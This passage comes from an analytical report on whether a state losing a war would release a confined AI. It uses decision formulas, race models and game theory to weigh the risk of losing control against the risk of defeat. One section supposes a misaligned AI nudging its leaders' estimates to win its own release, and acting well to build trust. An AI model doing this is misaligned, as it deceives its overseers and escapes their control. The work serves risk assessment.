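An AI might well change the outcome of such a war. Fearon expects AI to make ordinary forces more effective, as drones did for Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh and for Ukraine. He guesses that it would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. That would help a state trying to hold its capital. He also says an AI could greatly strengthen conventional operations in the short run if it could find every enemy intrusion in its own side's networks while disabling the enemy's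 networks, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

Pruet and colleagues describe another way in which a small improvement could have a sudden effect. Some military moves, such as reorganising supply lines, can look attractive at first and turn out badly only many decisions later. Suppose the enemy's staff can reliably think six decisions ahead. They wouldn't see a trap that closes at the seventh. An AI that can think only five decisions ahead couldn't set that trap, but one that can think eight ahead could. Such a trap needs no new weapons, and it may not need a release either. The AI could work out the plan while still confined and hand it to an officer, as long as the plan didn't have to change every few minutes.

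### What a lead in AI shows about military power

In 2024, Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models as at most equal to those of America's second-tier laboratories. Huawei's leading AI chip gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of a comparable Nvidia chip. He expected that within a few years, better American algorithms would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he did not think the lead was safe. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might be able to build larger clusters.

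He also thought that China could steal the algorithms or the model weights because security at American laboratories was poor. A stolen copy could erase a years-long lead overnight. A release might make theft easier, because an AI running on many military computers would mean more copies to steal.

By February 2026, only a few countries were producing the most advanced models, but many groups were not far behind, according to Pruet and colleagues. They note that models have tended to improve at many tasks together, so a group that reaches one threshold first may well reach others first too. Such a lead is some evidence about who would have the more capable AI in a war, but much weaker evidence about who would win.

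A release might not win the conflict, partly because armed forces take a long time to absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI depends mainly on how militaries absorb it. He compared a military that can't do so to someone sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Fearon similarly says that a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other.

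Slow military adoption is usually a reason to expect less from a lead in AI. It could also give a losing owner a reason to release its AI, since an AI that commands drones itself doesn't have to wait for officers to learn how to use it. The AI would still need drones and someone to connect it to them.

The owner's computing power and how quickly the state can use it also matter. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long it would take to redirect its computers to a national purpose after a political decision. A country that has the best model but whose computers are mostly privately owned could be slower in a crisis than a rival with a slightly worse model and closer links between its computing and its army.

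### When leaders only believe in the advantage

Leaders act on what they believe the AI can do. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close it actually is. He is writing about attacks on a rival's AI programme, but the point applies equally to a group's own AI. The high command may release its AI in the mistaken belief that this would save the capital, or underestimate the AI and keep it confined when a release would have won the conflict.

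The available advice would not settle whether a release would win the conflict. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Nuclear deterrence also depends partly on belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the impression that an adversary can locate a state's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence, even if the adversary can't.

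Fearon thinks leaders who calmly considered a first strike would see how uncertain its success was and rarely find it worth the risk. He expects more danger from a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. The leaders of a losing state are close to that situation.

An assessor therefore needs two separate probabilities. The first is the chance that the leaders come to believe a release would win, which affects how likely they are to order it. The second is the chance that it would in fact win. If the first is 40% and the second 5%, most releases ordered because of that belief will fail.

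### Harm without victory

A release that fails to win can still do enormous harm. Sotala introduced the term *major strategic advantage* for an AI's lead in technology or other means that is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale with ten million or more deaths.

He wanted the term because the usual focus on world domination leaves out some terrible outcomes. An AI could destroy humanity and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world. A misaligned AI might also want only more freedom to act, or protection against other AIs, and it might move too early and kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed attempt. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

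The two thresholds can be far apart in a disarming strike. Suppose a released AI helps its owner destroy 95% of an enemy's 300 warheads. That would be an extraordinary military success, but 15 warheads would survive. If each killed 700,000 people, 10.5 million would die. The owner would have lost its cities, and the release would count as a catastrophe even though the AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

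So Fearon's argument is only partly reassuring. Better countermeasures make a release less likely to bring total victory, but they work by ensuring that some weapons survive to strike back. They also don't stop an owner who wrongly believes the countermeasures will fail.

### Questions for an assessor

If the enemy has nuclear forces that could survive an attack, the chance of total victory is probably very low whatever the other answers are. The chance that a release saves a city and the chance that the leaders expect it to win need separate estimates.

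| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the owner need in order to avoid defeat? | Its war aims, how long the front can hold, and which side has nuclear weapons |
| What could the AI do free that it can't do by advice? | Simulated battles that compare the AI's advice with direct command, and the number of useful actions that lapse for lack of approval |
| Would the effect come in time? | How many drones and weapons already exist, how many the AI could control at once, and how long factories need to make more |
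| Could the enemy still retaliate? | The number of its submarines at sea, the isolation of its command systems, and whether it has other ways to deliver a bomb |
| How large is the owner's lead, and would it last? | A current comparison of both sides' best models, signs of stolen weights, and the computing power each could use within days |
| Do the leaders believe a release would win? | What their briefings claim, who wrote them, and whether anyone independent of the AI has checked the estimates |
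| What harm could a failed release do? | Which weapons and laboratories the AI could reach, and how the enemy has said it would respond |

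## Working out whether the owner would choose to release

The leaders in the opening case have to choose between two dangers. If they release the AI, they may lose control of it. If they keep it confined, the enemy will probably win the war, and may then lose control of an AI of its own. A short calculation can show how large a risk of losing control the leaders would accept to avoid defeat. It uses four numbers, all as the leaders themselves estimate them:

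- p, the chance that a release ends in loss of control
- q, the chance that the rival prevails if the owner holds back
- r, the chance that the rival, having prevailed, loses control of its own AI
- d, the value to the owner of living under a rival that keeps control

Victory and the status quo both count as 1, and catastrophe counts as 0, whichever side's AI causes it. The calculation holds the rival's behaviour fixed, so the rival doesn't attack or free its own AI when it hears of the plan. It also assumes at first that a release always wins if the owner keeps control.

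### The release inequality

Releasing the AI is then worth 1 − p. Holding back turns out well with probability 1 − q. Otherwise the rival prevails, and the owner gets d if the rival keeps control of its AI and nothing if it doesn't. So the owner releases when

1 − p > (1 − q) + q(1 − r)d.

Rearranging this gives the owner's tolerance, the largest risk of losing control that it would accept:

p* = q × [1 − (1 − r)d].

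The part in square brackets is what the owner loses if the rival wins. It is large if the owner expects the rival to lose control of its AI, or if the owner would hate living under the rival. The owner's *enmity*, 1 − d, is how much worse it rates a rival's victory than its own.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that fits this formula, although it is about developing a superintelligence rather than releasing one. The United States is about to build one and is 90% confident of controlling it, so p is 10%. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, so q is 20%. In the example, Chinese dominance and loss of control are equally bad, so d is zero. Going ahead is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.8, so the United States goes ahead. Here r makes no difference, because an owner that sees no value in life under China has no reason to care whether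 China keeps control.

Katzke and Futerman describe how a "realist" state would behave, one that puts its own survival first and counts being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. They don't recommend the choice. The political scientist Nathan Sears had argued that states should be eager to remove a threat to humanity because it also threatens every state. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may still accept that threat if removing it would expose the state to a more likely one.

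The result depends heavily on d being zero. If r is 10%, holding back is worth 0.8 + 0.18d, which exceeds 0.9 once d is above about 0.56. A government would therefore hold back if it thought life under a dominant China would be a little more than half as good as the status quo. That opinion isn't absurd, since most West Germans and Japanese in 1960 would probably have rated life after defeat well above zero. But they regained their independence, which a rival with a decisive advantage might never have to grant.

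The losing state in the opening case has a much higher q. Suppose its leaders put it at 80%, with r at 10% and d at 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56, so they would accept up to a 44% risk of losing control. That is close to a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, even though they think defeat would take away only half of what they value. If they were certain of defeat, they would accept a risk of up to 55%. Above that, they would do better to hold back and live under the enemy.

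With r at 10%, the tolerance varies as follows.

| Chance of defeat if the owner holds back (q) | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 15% |
| 99% | 99% | 54% | 19% |

An owner's enmity toward its rival affects how much risk it accepts about as much as the military situation does. An owner with a 99% chance of losing to a rival it could live with (0.9) accepts slightly less risk than an owner with a 20% chance of losing to a rival it dreads. Judging the likelihood of a release therefore requires considering both.

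The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, was at the other end of the scale. Discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind. His d would be close to 1, because he saw the difference between victory and slavery as tiny compared with extinction. But at d = 1 the tolerance is still q × r, or 8% in the opening case. Even a leader who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would release the AI if he thought the enemy was likely to win and careless enough with its own AI.

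### When a release might not win

A release may fail to win the war even if the AI stays under control. Let s be the chance that the rival still prevails after such a release, and let L be the loss from defeat, 1 − (1 − r)d. The tolerance becomes

p* = (q − s)L / (1 − sL).

In the opening case, q is 80% and L is 0.55. If s is zero, the tolerance is 44%, as before. If the enemy keeps a 20% chance of winning, the tolerance falls to 37%. It falls to 28% if the enemy keeps a 40% chance, and to 16% if it keeps 60%. If the release wouldn't change the enemy's chances at all, the leaders should accept no risk. In Katzke and Futerman's example, going ahead would have to cut China's chance of winning from 20% to about 11% to be worth a 10% risk of losing control.

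Leaders can only act on their own estimate of how much a release would reduce the enemy's chances of winning. Suppose they think it would cut those chances from 80% to 20%, when it would really cut them to 76%. They would accept a risk of up to 37%, but the actual reduction would justify a risk of less than 4%.

The formula also helps explain why partial releases are so easy to approve. Letting the AI run air defence for one night might reduce the enemy's chances only from 80% to 78%. Even that would be worth a risk of nearly 2%, and most leaders would probably think one night's risk was lower.

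### Risking extinction rather than accepting defeat

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses more extreme numbers. Military leaders might estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, which could lead to extinction, and that refraining would bring a 99% chance of losing the war. The paper argues that rational leaders may accept the 10% risk because people at war often see the war as a struggle for existence.

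The formula supports this, even if the leaders don't think they are fighting for their existence. If the rival would certainly keep control of its own AI, they would release at any d below about 0.9. If the rival has the same 10% chance of losing control, almost any preference for winning is enough, because holding back would expose them to nearly the same risk of catastrophe and they would also lose the war. The conclusion holds fairly well even if release is less effective. If it only cut the chance of defeat from 99% to 50%, leaders who rated defeat below about 0.8 would still release, again assuming the rival kept control.

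It is less clear how often leaders face such odds. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the 99% as an illustration, and a leader that close to defeat may have few drones and factories left for an AI to use. They cite the Cold War as historical support. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even, which suggests that a leader can stay in a confrontation while believing the risk of catastrophe is that high. But the risk in Cuba grew out of many moves by both sides, whereas an order to release an AI might create the whole risk by itself.

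The choice is also rational only from the owner's point of view. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to carbon emissions, where each company weighs its own profits and the harm falls on everyone. An uncontrolled AI could kill people in neutral countries who had nothing to gain from the war, and the leaders won't take those deaths into account unless they care about them. If that concern led the leaders in the opening case to give a catastrophe ten times the weight, their tolerance would fall from 44% to about 12%.

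### Gambling for resurrection

The leaders decide whether to release the AI, but the whole population lives with the result, and the two groups may not share the single view of defeat assumed so far. A president may be killed after a defeat in which his country loses two provinces. Suppose the people of the losing state would rate life under the enemy at 0.9, while their leaders expect to be hanged and rate it at zero. With q at 80% and r at 10%, the people would accept a 15% risk of losing control and the leaders an 80% risk. If the actual risk is between those figures, the leaders would order a release that their people would refuse.

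Political scientists call this kind of behaviour *gambling for resurrection*. A leader who will lose office, or worse, if the war ends now has little to lose from a desperate offensive, and success would save him. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat it as a problem of supervision. Heads of state know much more than their citizens about a foreign intervention, so citizens can't easily tell whether a leader is acting in their interest. Their attempts to keep him in check can give him a reason to take risks.

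Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, argue that the leader doesn't need to know anything his people don't. In their model, he cares only about staying in office and needs the support of more than half of the people who have a say in whether he stays. The outcome of the war, x, runs from 0 to 1, and each of these people is more likely to support him the better it is. For a group of n people, his chance of staying in office is approximately

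Φ[√n(x − 1/2)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. His chance is therefore close to zero for bad outcomes, climbs steeply around x = 0.5 and then levels off. Below the steep part he gains from taking risks, and above it he gains from avoiding them.

Suppose a group of 200 people, the size Goemans and Fey use in their graphs, is in a war heading for an outcome of 0.4. If the leader accepts that outcome, he has an 8% chance of staying in office. If he instead orders an operation with a two-thirds chance of an outcome of 0.6 and a one-third chance of 0, the average outcome for his country is still 0.4, but his chance of staying rises to 61%. He would even prefer an operation with the odds reversed to accepting 0.4. It would halve the country's average outcome but give him a 31% chance of staying.

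His people would do better to promise not to remove him for losing. But they have no reason to keep that promise after a defeat, so he can't rely on it. Goemans and Fey find that this mechanism contributed to Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917.

Releasing an AI differs from launching a desperate offensive because a leader usually survives a failed offensive, at least for a while, whereas an uncontrolled AI might kill him. A leader who expects only to lose an election would be foolish to take that risk to save his career. The argument applies fully only to leaders who expect to lose their lives or freedom, or who value power nearly as much as life. Whether a leader would choose to release an AI therefore depends partly on what would happen to him personally after a defeat.

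A safe place to flee to might restrain them. Krcmaric, in *The Price of Justice*, argues that international prosecutions have closed this exit for leaders responsible for atrocities, who therefore cling to power and gamble for resurrection. Until 1998 such leaders went into exile at almost the same rate as others. That year, the International Criminal Court was created and Britain arrested Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) reports that leaders who presided over mass atrocities have since been about six times less likely to go into exile. This is good evidence that fewer of them leave, though it doesn't by itself show that those who stay take wilder risks in war. It does mean that a modern leader responsible for atrocities may have a much lower d than his predecessors had.

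The type of government may matter too. In his study of the First World War, Goemans argues that democracies tend to leave a losing war quickly to satisfy the public, and that autocracies do the same so that their internal enemies don't overthrow them. He expects mixed regimes to gamble instead, because their leaders see little extra risk in fighting on. In these regimes, several groups compete for power but much of the population has no share in it. If he is right, the most repressive owner isn't necessarily the most likely to release its AI.

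Whose risk tolerance counts also depends on who can order the release. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when several research groups could each release a dangerous technology, the least cautious group may decide for everyone. The same can happen within a government. Suppose three officials would accept risks of up to 15%, 44% and 80%. The limit is 15% if all three have to agree to release the AI, but 80% if any one of them can release it alone.

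### How the leaders could get the numbers wrong

Nobody knows p, and experts disagree widely about it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites a survey of AI scientists in which the median respondent saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That figure is only a rough guide, because it covers advanced AI in general. The leaders need a figure for one AI that has already given its testers reason for doubt, and for the specific limits they plan to lift. They may also have little research of their own, since Katzke and Futerman expect a race to draw resources away from work on control.

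Suppose half of the leaders' advisers put the risk at 2% and the other half at 70%. If the leaders trust both camps equally, the average is 36%, which is below their tolerance of 44%, so they release. More cautious leaders would plan for the 70% and hold back. On the scale from 0 to 1, holding back is worth 0.56 and releasing on the average estimate is worth 0.64. A test that showed which camp was right would raise their prospects to 0.77, because they could then release the AI only if the risk was 2%. They should therefore wait for the test if the front can hold that long. A desperate owner may skip it because there is no time, even though it would gain more from testing than from releasing immediately.

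Leaders may also underestimate the danger of fully losing control of an AI, because they have watched cities fall but nobody has lived through that. If they have loosened the AI's limits 20 times without an accident, they will probably feel reassured. Yet even if each loosening had carried a 14% risk of an accident, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of getting through all 20 safely. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety if a misaligned AI is behaving well to build trust. But people sometimes exaggerate unfamiliar dangers, as many do with nuclear power, and leaders who grew up with stories of murderous machines might put p too high. Underestimation seems more likely in a losing war, when everyone making the decision wants the release to be safe, but this is a guess.

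Leaders who already rely on the AI's advice may also ask it for some of these numbers. A misaligned AI could then change their decision using only plausible figures. Suppose an honest estimate gives the enemy a 70% chance of winning if the owner holds back and 30% after a release, with a 40% risk of losing control. With L still at 0.55, the tolerance is about 26%, so the leaders should hold back. If the AI reports 80%, 20% and 35% instead, the tolerance rises to 37% and they should release. Each figure has moved by ten percentage points or less, and would be hard to disprove during a war. A loyal AI might also recommend its own release, so the recommendation alone is weak evidence of whether the AI is loyal.

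Treating every loss of control as worth zero is also a simplification. Leaders might imagine that an uncontrolled AI would leave them alive and reasonably comfortable. If they valued that outcome at 0.2, their tolerance in the opening case would rise from 44% to about 53%.

### Surrender and negotiation

The calculation allows the owner only two choices, to release the AI or to keep fighting without it, but its leaders could also negotiate. Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model of why wars happen. War gives each side a chance of winning everything, minus what the fighting destroys. A bargain gives each side a guaranteed share and destroys nothing, so there should be some division that both prefer to war. They fight if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep the agreement. Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between AI and humanity, but Fearon developed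 it to explain wars between states, so it fits the owner and its enemy at least as well.

Suppose the leaders think p is 30%. A release is then worth 0.7 to them and holding back is worth 0.56, so they need terms worth more than 0.7. An enemy that doesn't know about the AI sees only an army in retreat and will probably offer less. The leaders could get a better offer by revealing the AI in the sealed building, but the enemy might then bomb the building.

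Trust would be hard to establish too. Goldstein argues that bargains fail when one side's power is changing fast, because the side that grows stronger will want to renegotiate. A ceasefire would leave the owner with an AI it could still release next year, and the enemy might be improving an AI of its own. Goldstein's other worry, that AIs and humans may lack shared reference points for limiting a war, is less relevant here because two states both have cities, borders and prisoners, and each can offer to leave the other's alone.

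Surrender is the simplest alternative. Surrendering before the capital falls would probably be better than being conquered, since fewer people would die. It also lets the leaders ask for their own safety. If the enemy credibly promised them safe exile and this raised their d from zero to 0.5, their tolerance in the opening case would fall from 80% to 44%. Such promises have been harder to believe since Pinochet's arrest.

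The enemy may refuse to make the concessions needed for peace, even if it knows that the losing leader will gamble otherwise. In Goemans and Fey's model, a leader who could raise his chance of staying in office to 61% by gambling would reject any settlement worth less than about 0.52, although he is on course to get only 0.4 from the war. The enemy won't concede the difference when the outcome matters more to the losing leader's supporters than to its own. But in their model the enemy gains if the gamble fails, whereas an uncontrolled AI might destroy the enemy too. An enemy that understood what the leaders were considering would therefore have more reason to offer terms they could accept.

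## Adding the rivals to the calculation

The release inequality treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed, whatever the owner does. A real enemy might release its own AI in response, or release it first because it expected the owner to do the same. Each side would have to guess what the other was about to do, and the risk it accepted would depend on that guess. Economists and political scientists have modelled several contests of this kind. Nearly all of this work is about groups racing to build a powerful AI, so some of the results apply better than others to releasing a finished one.

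### A race in which safety costs speed

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

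Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, the weaker of two teams usually can't close the gap in skill even by dropping all its precautions. If µ is well below 1, a weak team can often win by being reckless. The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

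When there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the equilibrium is easy to work out. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability and s its level of safety. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that at s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as

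s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

This agrees with the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it, while staying behind is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. At enmity 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. At enmity 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety, so there is no disaster.

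The leader wins in all three cases, but when enmity is high it has to take large risks to stay ahead. If the same holds for confined AIs, having an enemy close behind that hated the idea of coming second could be enough to make a state loosen its AI's limits, even if the state was neither losing a war nor expecting to lose one.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider a case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this is close to real AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also takes slightly more risk in the one race in n that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. These effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

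In another case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. The weakest teams take the most risk, but the strongest team still wins.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, µ and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
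| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

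Complete ignorance is the safest case, which is consistent with the claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises as teams learn more about each other. But that claim does not always hold. The second row of the table shows that when enmity is moderate, two teams that know everything can be safer than two teams that know only their own strength.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model, so the team with the higher score doesn't always win. A team ahead by k points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where m is what they call decisiveness and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20. They find that sharing information makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut their safety drastically if they learn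 that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive.

Luck plays a large part in most wars, so this result suggests that leaders who knew how good the enemy's AI was would generally take fewer risks. The Manhattan Project gives some support for this. The American government did not know how far Germany had got with its bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help the American bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

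*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds secrecy dangerous, but for a different reason. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time in response to each other's progress. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. The same could happen with confined AIs, which are easy to hide.

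### How far a release resembles cutting corners

Loosening an AI's limits is similar to choosing a lower safety level s, because both bring speed but raise the risk of disaster. The comparison works best for partial releases, since an owner can lift a few limits to keep ahead of a rival and lift more when the rival catches up. A full release in a crisis is closer to a single drop from high safety to low.

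*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that each team fixes its precautions before anyone has built an AI. A commenter on *AI arms race*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, objected that a laboratory might become much more careful once its leaders thought their work had become dangerous. The owner of a confined AI has already reached that point, with a working system and some test results, and can still wait a week to see how the front holds. This should make early releases less common than the model implies, although it makes little difference when the front is about to collapse.

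The model is also too optimistic about releases because it assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, so a reckless team that loses does no harm. But an army could free its AI, lose the war anyway and leave the AI running on computers in several countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this in a version where the loser's conduct also affects safety. The more the loser's conduct matters compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side's caution slows it just as much but removes only part of the danger.

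*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a decision closer to releasing a confined AI, which is when states put a risky technology into use before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 version of this work, a larger gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead can only make the race safer. The two models therefore give opposite results for a bitter war, and the 2022 one seems the better guide because it covers the decision to use a technology rather than the race to invent it.

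### The trust dilemma

These models assume the rivals are already racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that whether two states would start a race depends on trust. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because even the winner might face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy.

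They illustrate this with a table of payoffs that is easy to misread. By the usual convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player whose choices label the rows. Read in that way, their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the other state did, and there would be no dilemma. The game described in their text appears only if the first number belongs to the player whose choices label the columns. For either state, the payoffs are then:

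| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let h be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10h, and racing is worth 2h + (1 − h). The state should therefore hold back if h is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Even if it thought the rival was very likely to cheat, it could still do better by holding back. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that *verification*, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

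The low threshold depends on racing alone being worth only 2. A state that expected more from winning would need more trust:

| Value of racing alone | Holding back pays if the rival holds back with a chance above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 9 | 1 in 2 |
| 9.5 | 2 in 3 |
| 12 | Never |

If winning alone is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does (12 against 10 if the rival holds back, 1 against 0 if it races), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. So the two sides in this debate disagree mainly about whether winning alone would be better than nobody racing.

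Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show where the line falls without taking a side. Let A be the value of being first, B the value of being second, and x the chance that a careful country still comes first against a hurried one. If either country hurries, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

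and a coordination game, in which mutual caution is also stable, if the left side is smaller than c. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.1, the left side is 3.2. Two countries that put the shared cost at 3 would both hurry, but at 4 they could agree to be careful and have no reason to cheat.

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the same boundary as a probability of doom. If doom is R times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(1 + R). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the change is more gradual. Firms always race when the risk is low and always go slowly when it is high. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

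Abraham and colleagues also consider two countries that choose repeatedly between hurrying and being careful until one of them develops AGI. The threat that if one hurries, the other will hurry from then on can keep both careful, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. A state that expects its capital to fall within weeks has little future cooperation to lose, so this threat would hardly affect it.

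### When one side is losing

In Katzke and Futerman's game, mutual restraint leaves both states safe and at peace. In the opening case, if both sides kept their AIs confined, the leaders would still have to fight a war without AI command, which they expect to lose. An assurance that the enemy will hold back may therefore not be enough to persuade them to do the same.

This can be made precise with the estimates already given for the opening case, in which holding back is worth 0.56 to the leaders and life under the enemy 0.5. Let each released AI have a 30% chance of escaping human control, independently of the other. That is a lot, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable. Assume also that a side which releases alone wins if it keeps control, and that if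 both release and both keep control, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs for the losing side are then:

| | Enemy keeps its AI confined | Enemy releases its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps its AI confined | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Owner releases its AI | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The losing side gains from releasing its AI in both columns, by 0.14 if the enemy holds back (the first) and by only 0.02 if the enemy releases too (the second). Proof that the enemy would hold back would therefore make a release more attractive. The winning side values a war in which both AIs stay confined at about 0.8 and a release of its own at 0.7, so it would rather hold back unless it expects the losing side to release first. If it does expect that, both sides may release and end up with 0.37, which is worse for each than if neither had.

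The enemy's response could still deter the losing side. If the leaders thought the enemy was more than about 42% likely to notice the release and respond with its own, they would do better to hold back. But the enemy might not want to carry out this threat, since responding would gain it only 0.02. If each released AI had a 40% chance of escaping control, responding would leave the enemy worse off than doing nothing (0.27 against 0.30), while the losing side would still gain by releasing alone. A more dangerous AI can therefore make the threat less believable.

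Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar imbalance in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about pausing the development of superintelligence. They let the cost of catastrophe, C, be larger than the value of winning, which they set at 1. A state that wins after racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that wins after pausing never does. They sort the results into four "worlds":

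- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

The range for "Subversion" can be wide under their formulas. Suppose the winner gets everything, both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader then pauses, even against a racing rival, once C is above about 1.4. The trailing state keeps racing, even against a paused leader, until C is above about 3.6. So if both put the cost of catastrophe at twice the value of winning (C = 2), only the leader pauses.

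Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and they cite public statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes since 2023. This is reasonable evidence of how governments talk in peacetime, but it is much less clear that a government about to lose its capital would give C the same value.

There is also some experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round a player could move safely by 1 step or unsafely by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback if he won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on his group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending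 after each further round.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. A later analysis found that an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses.

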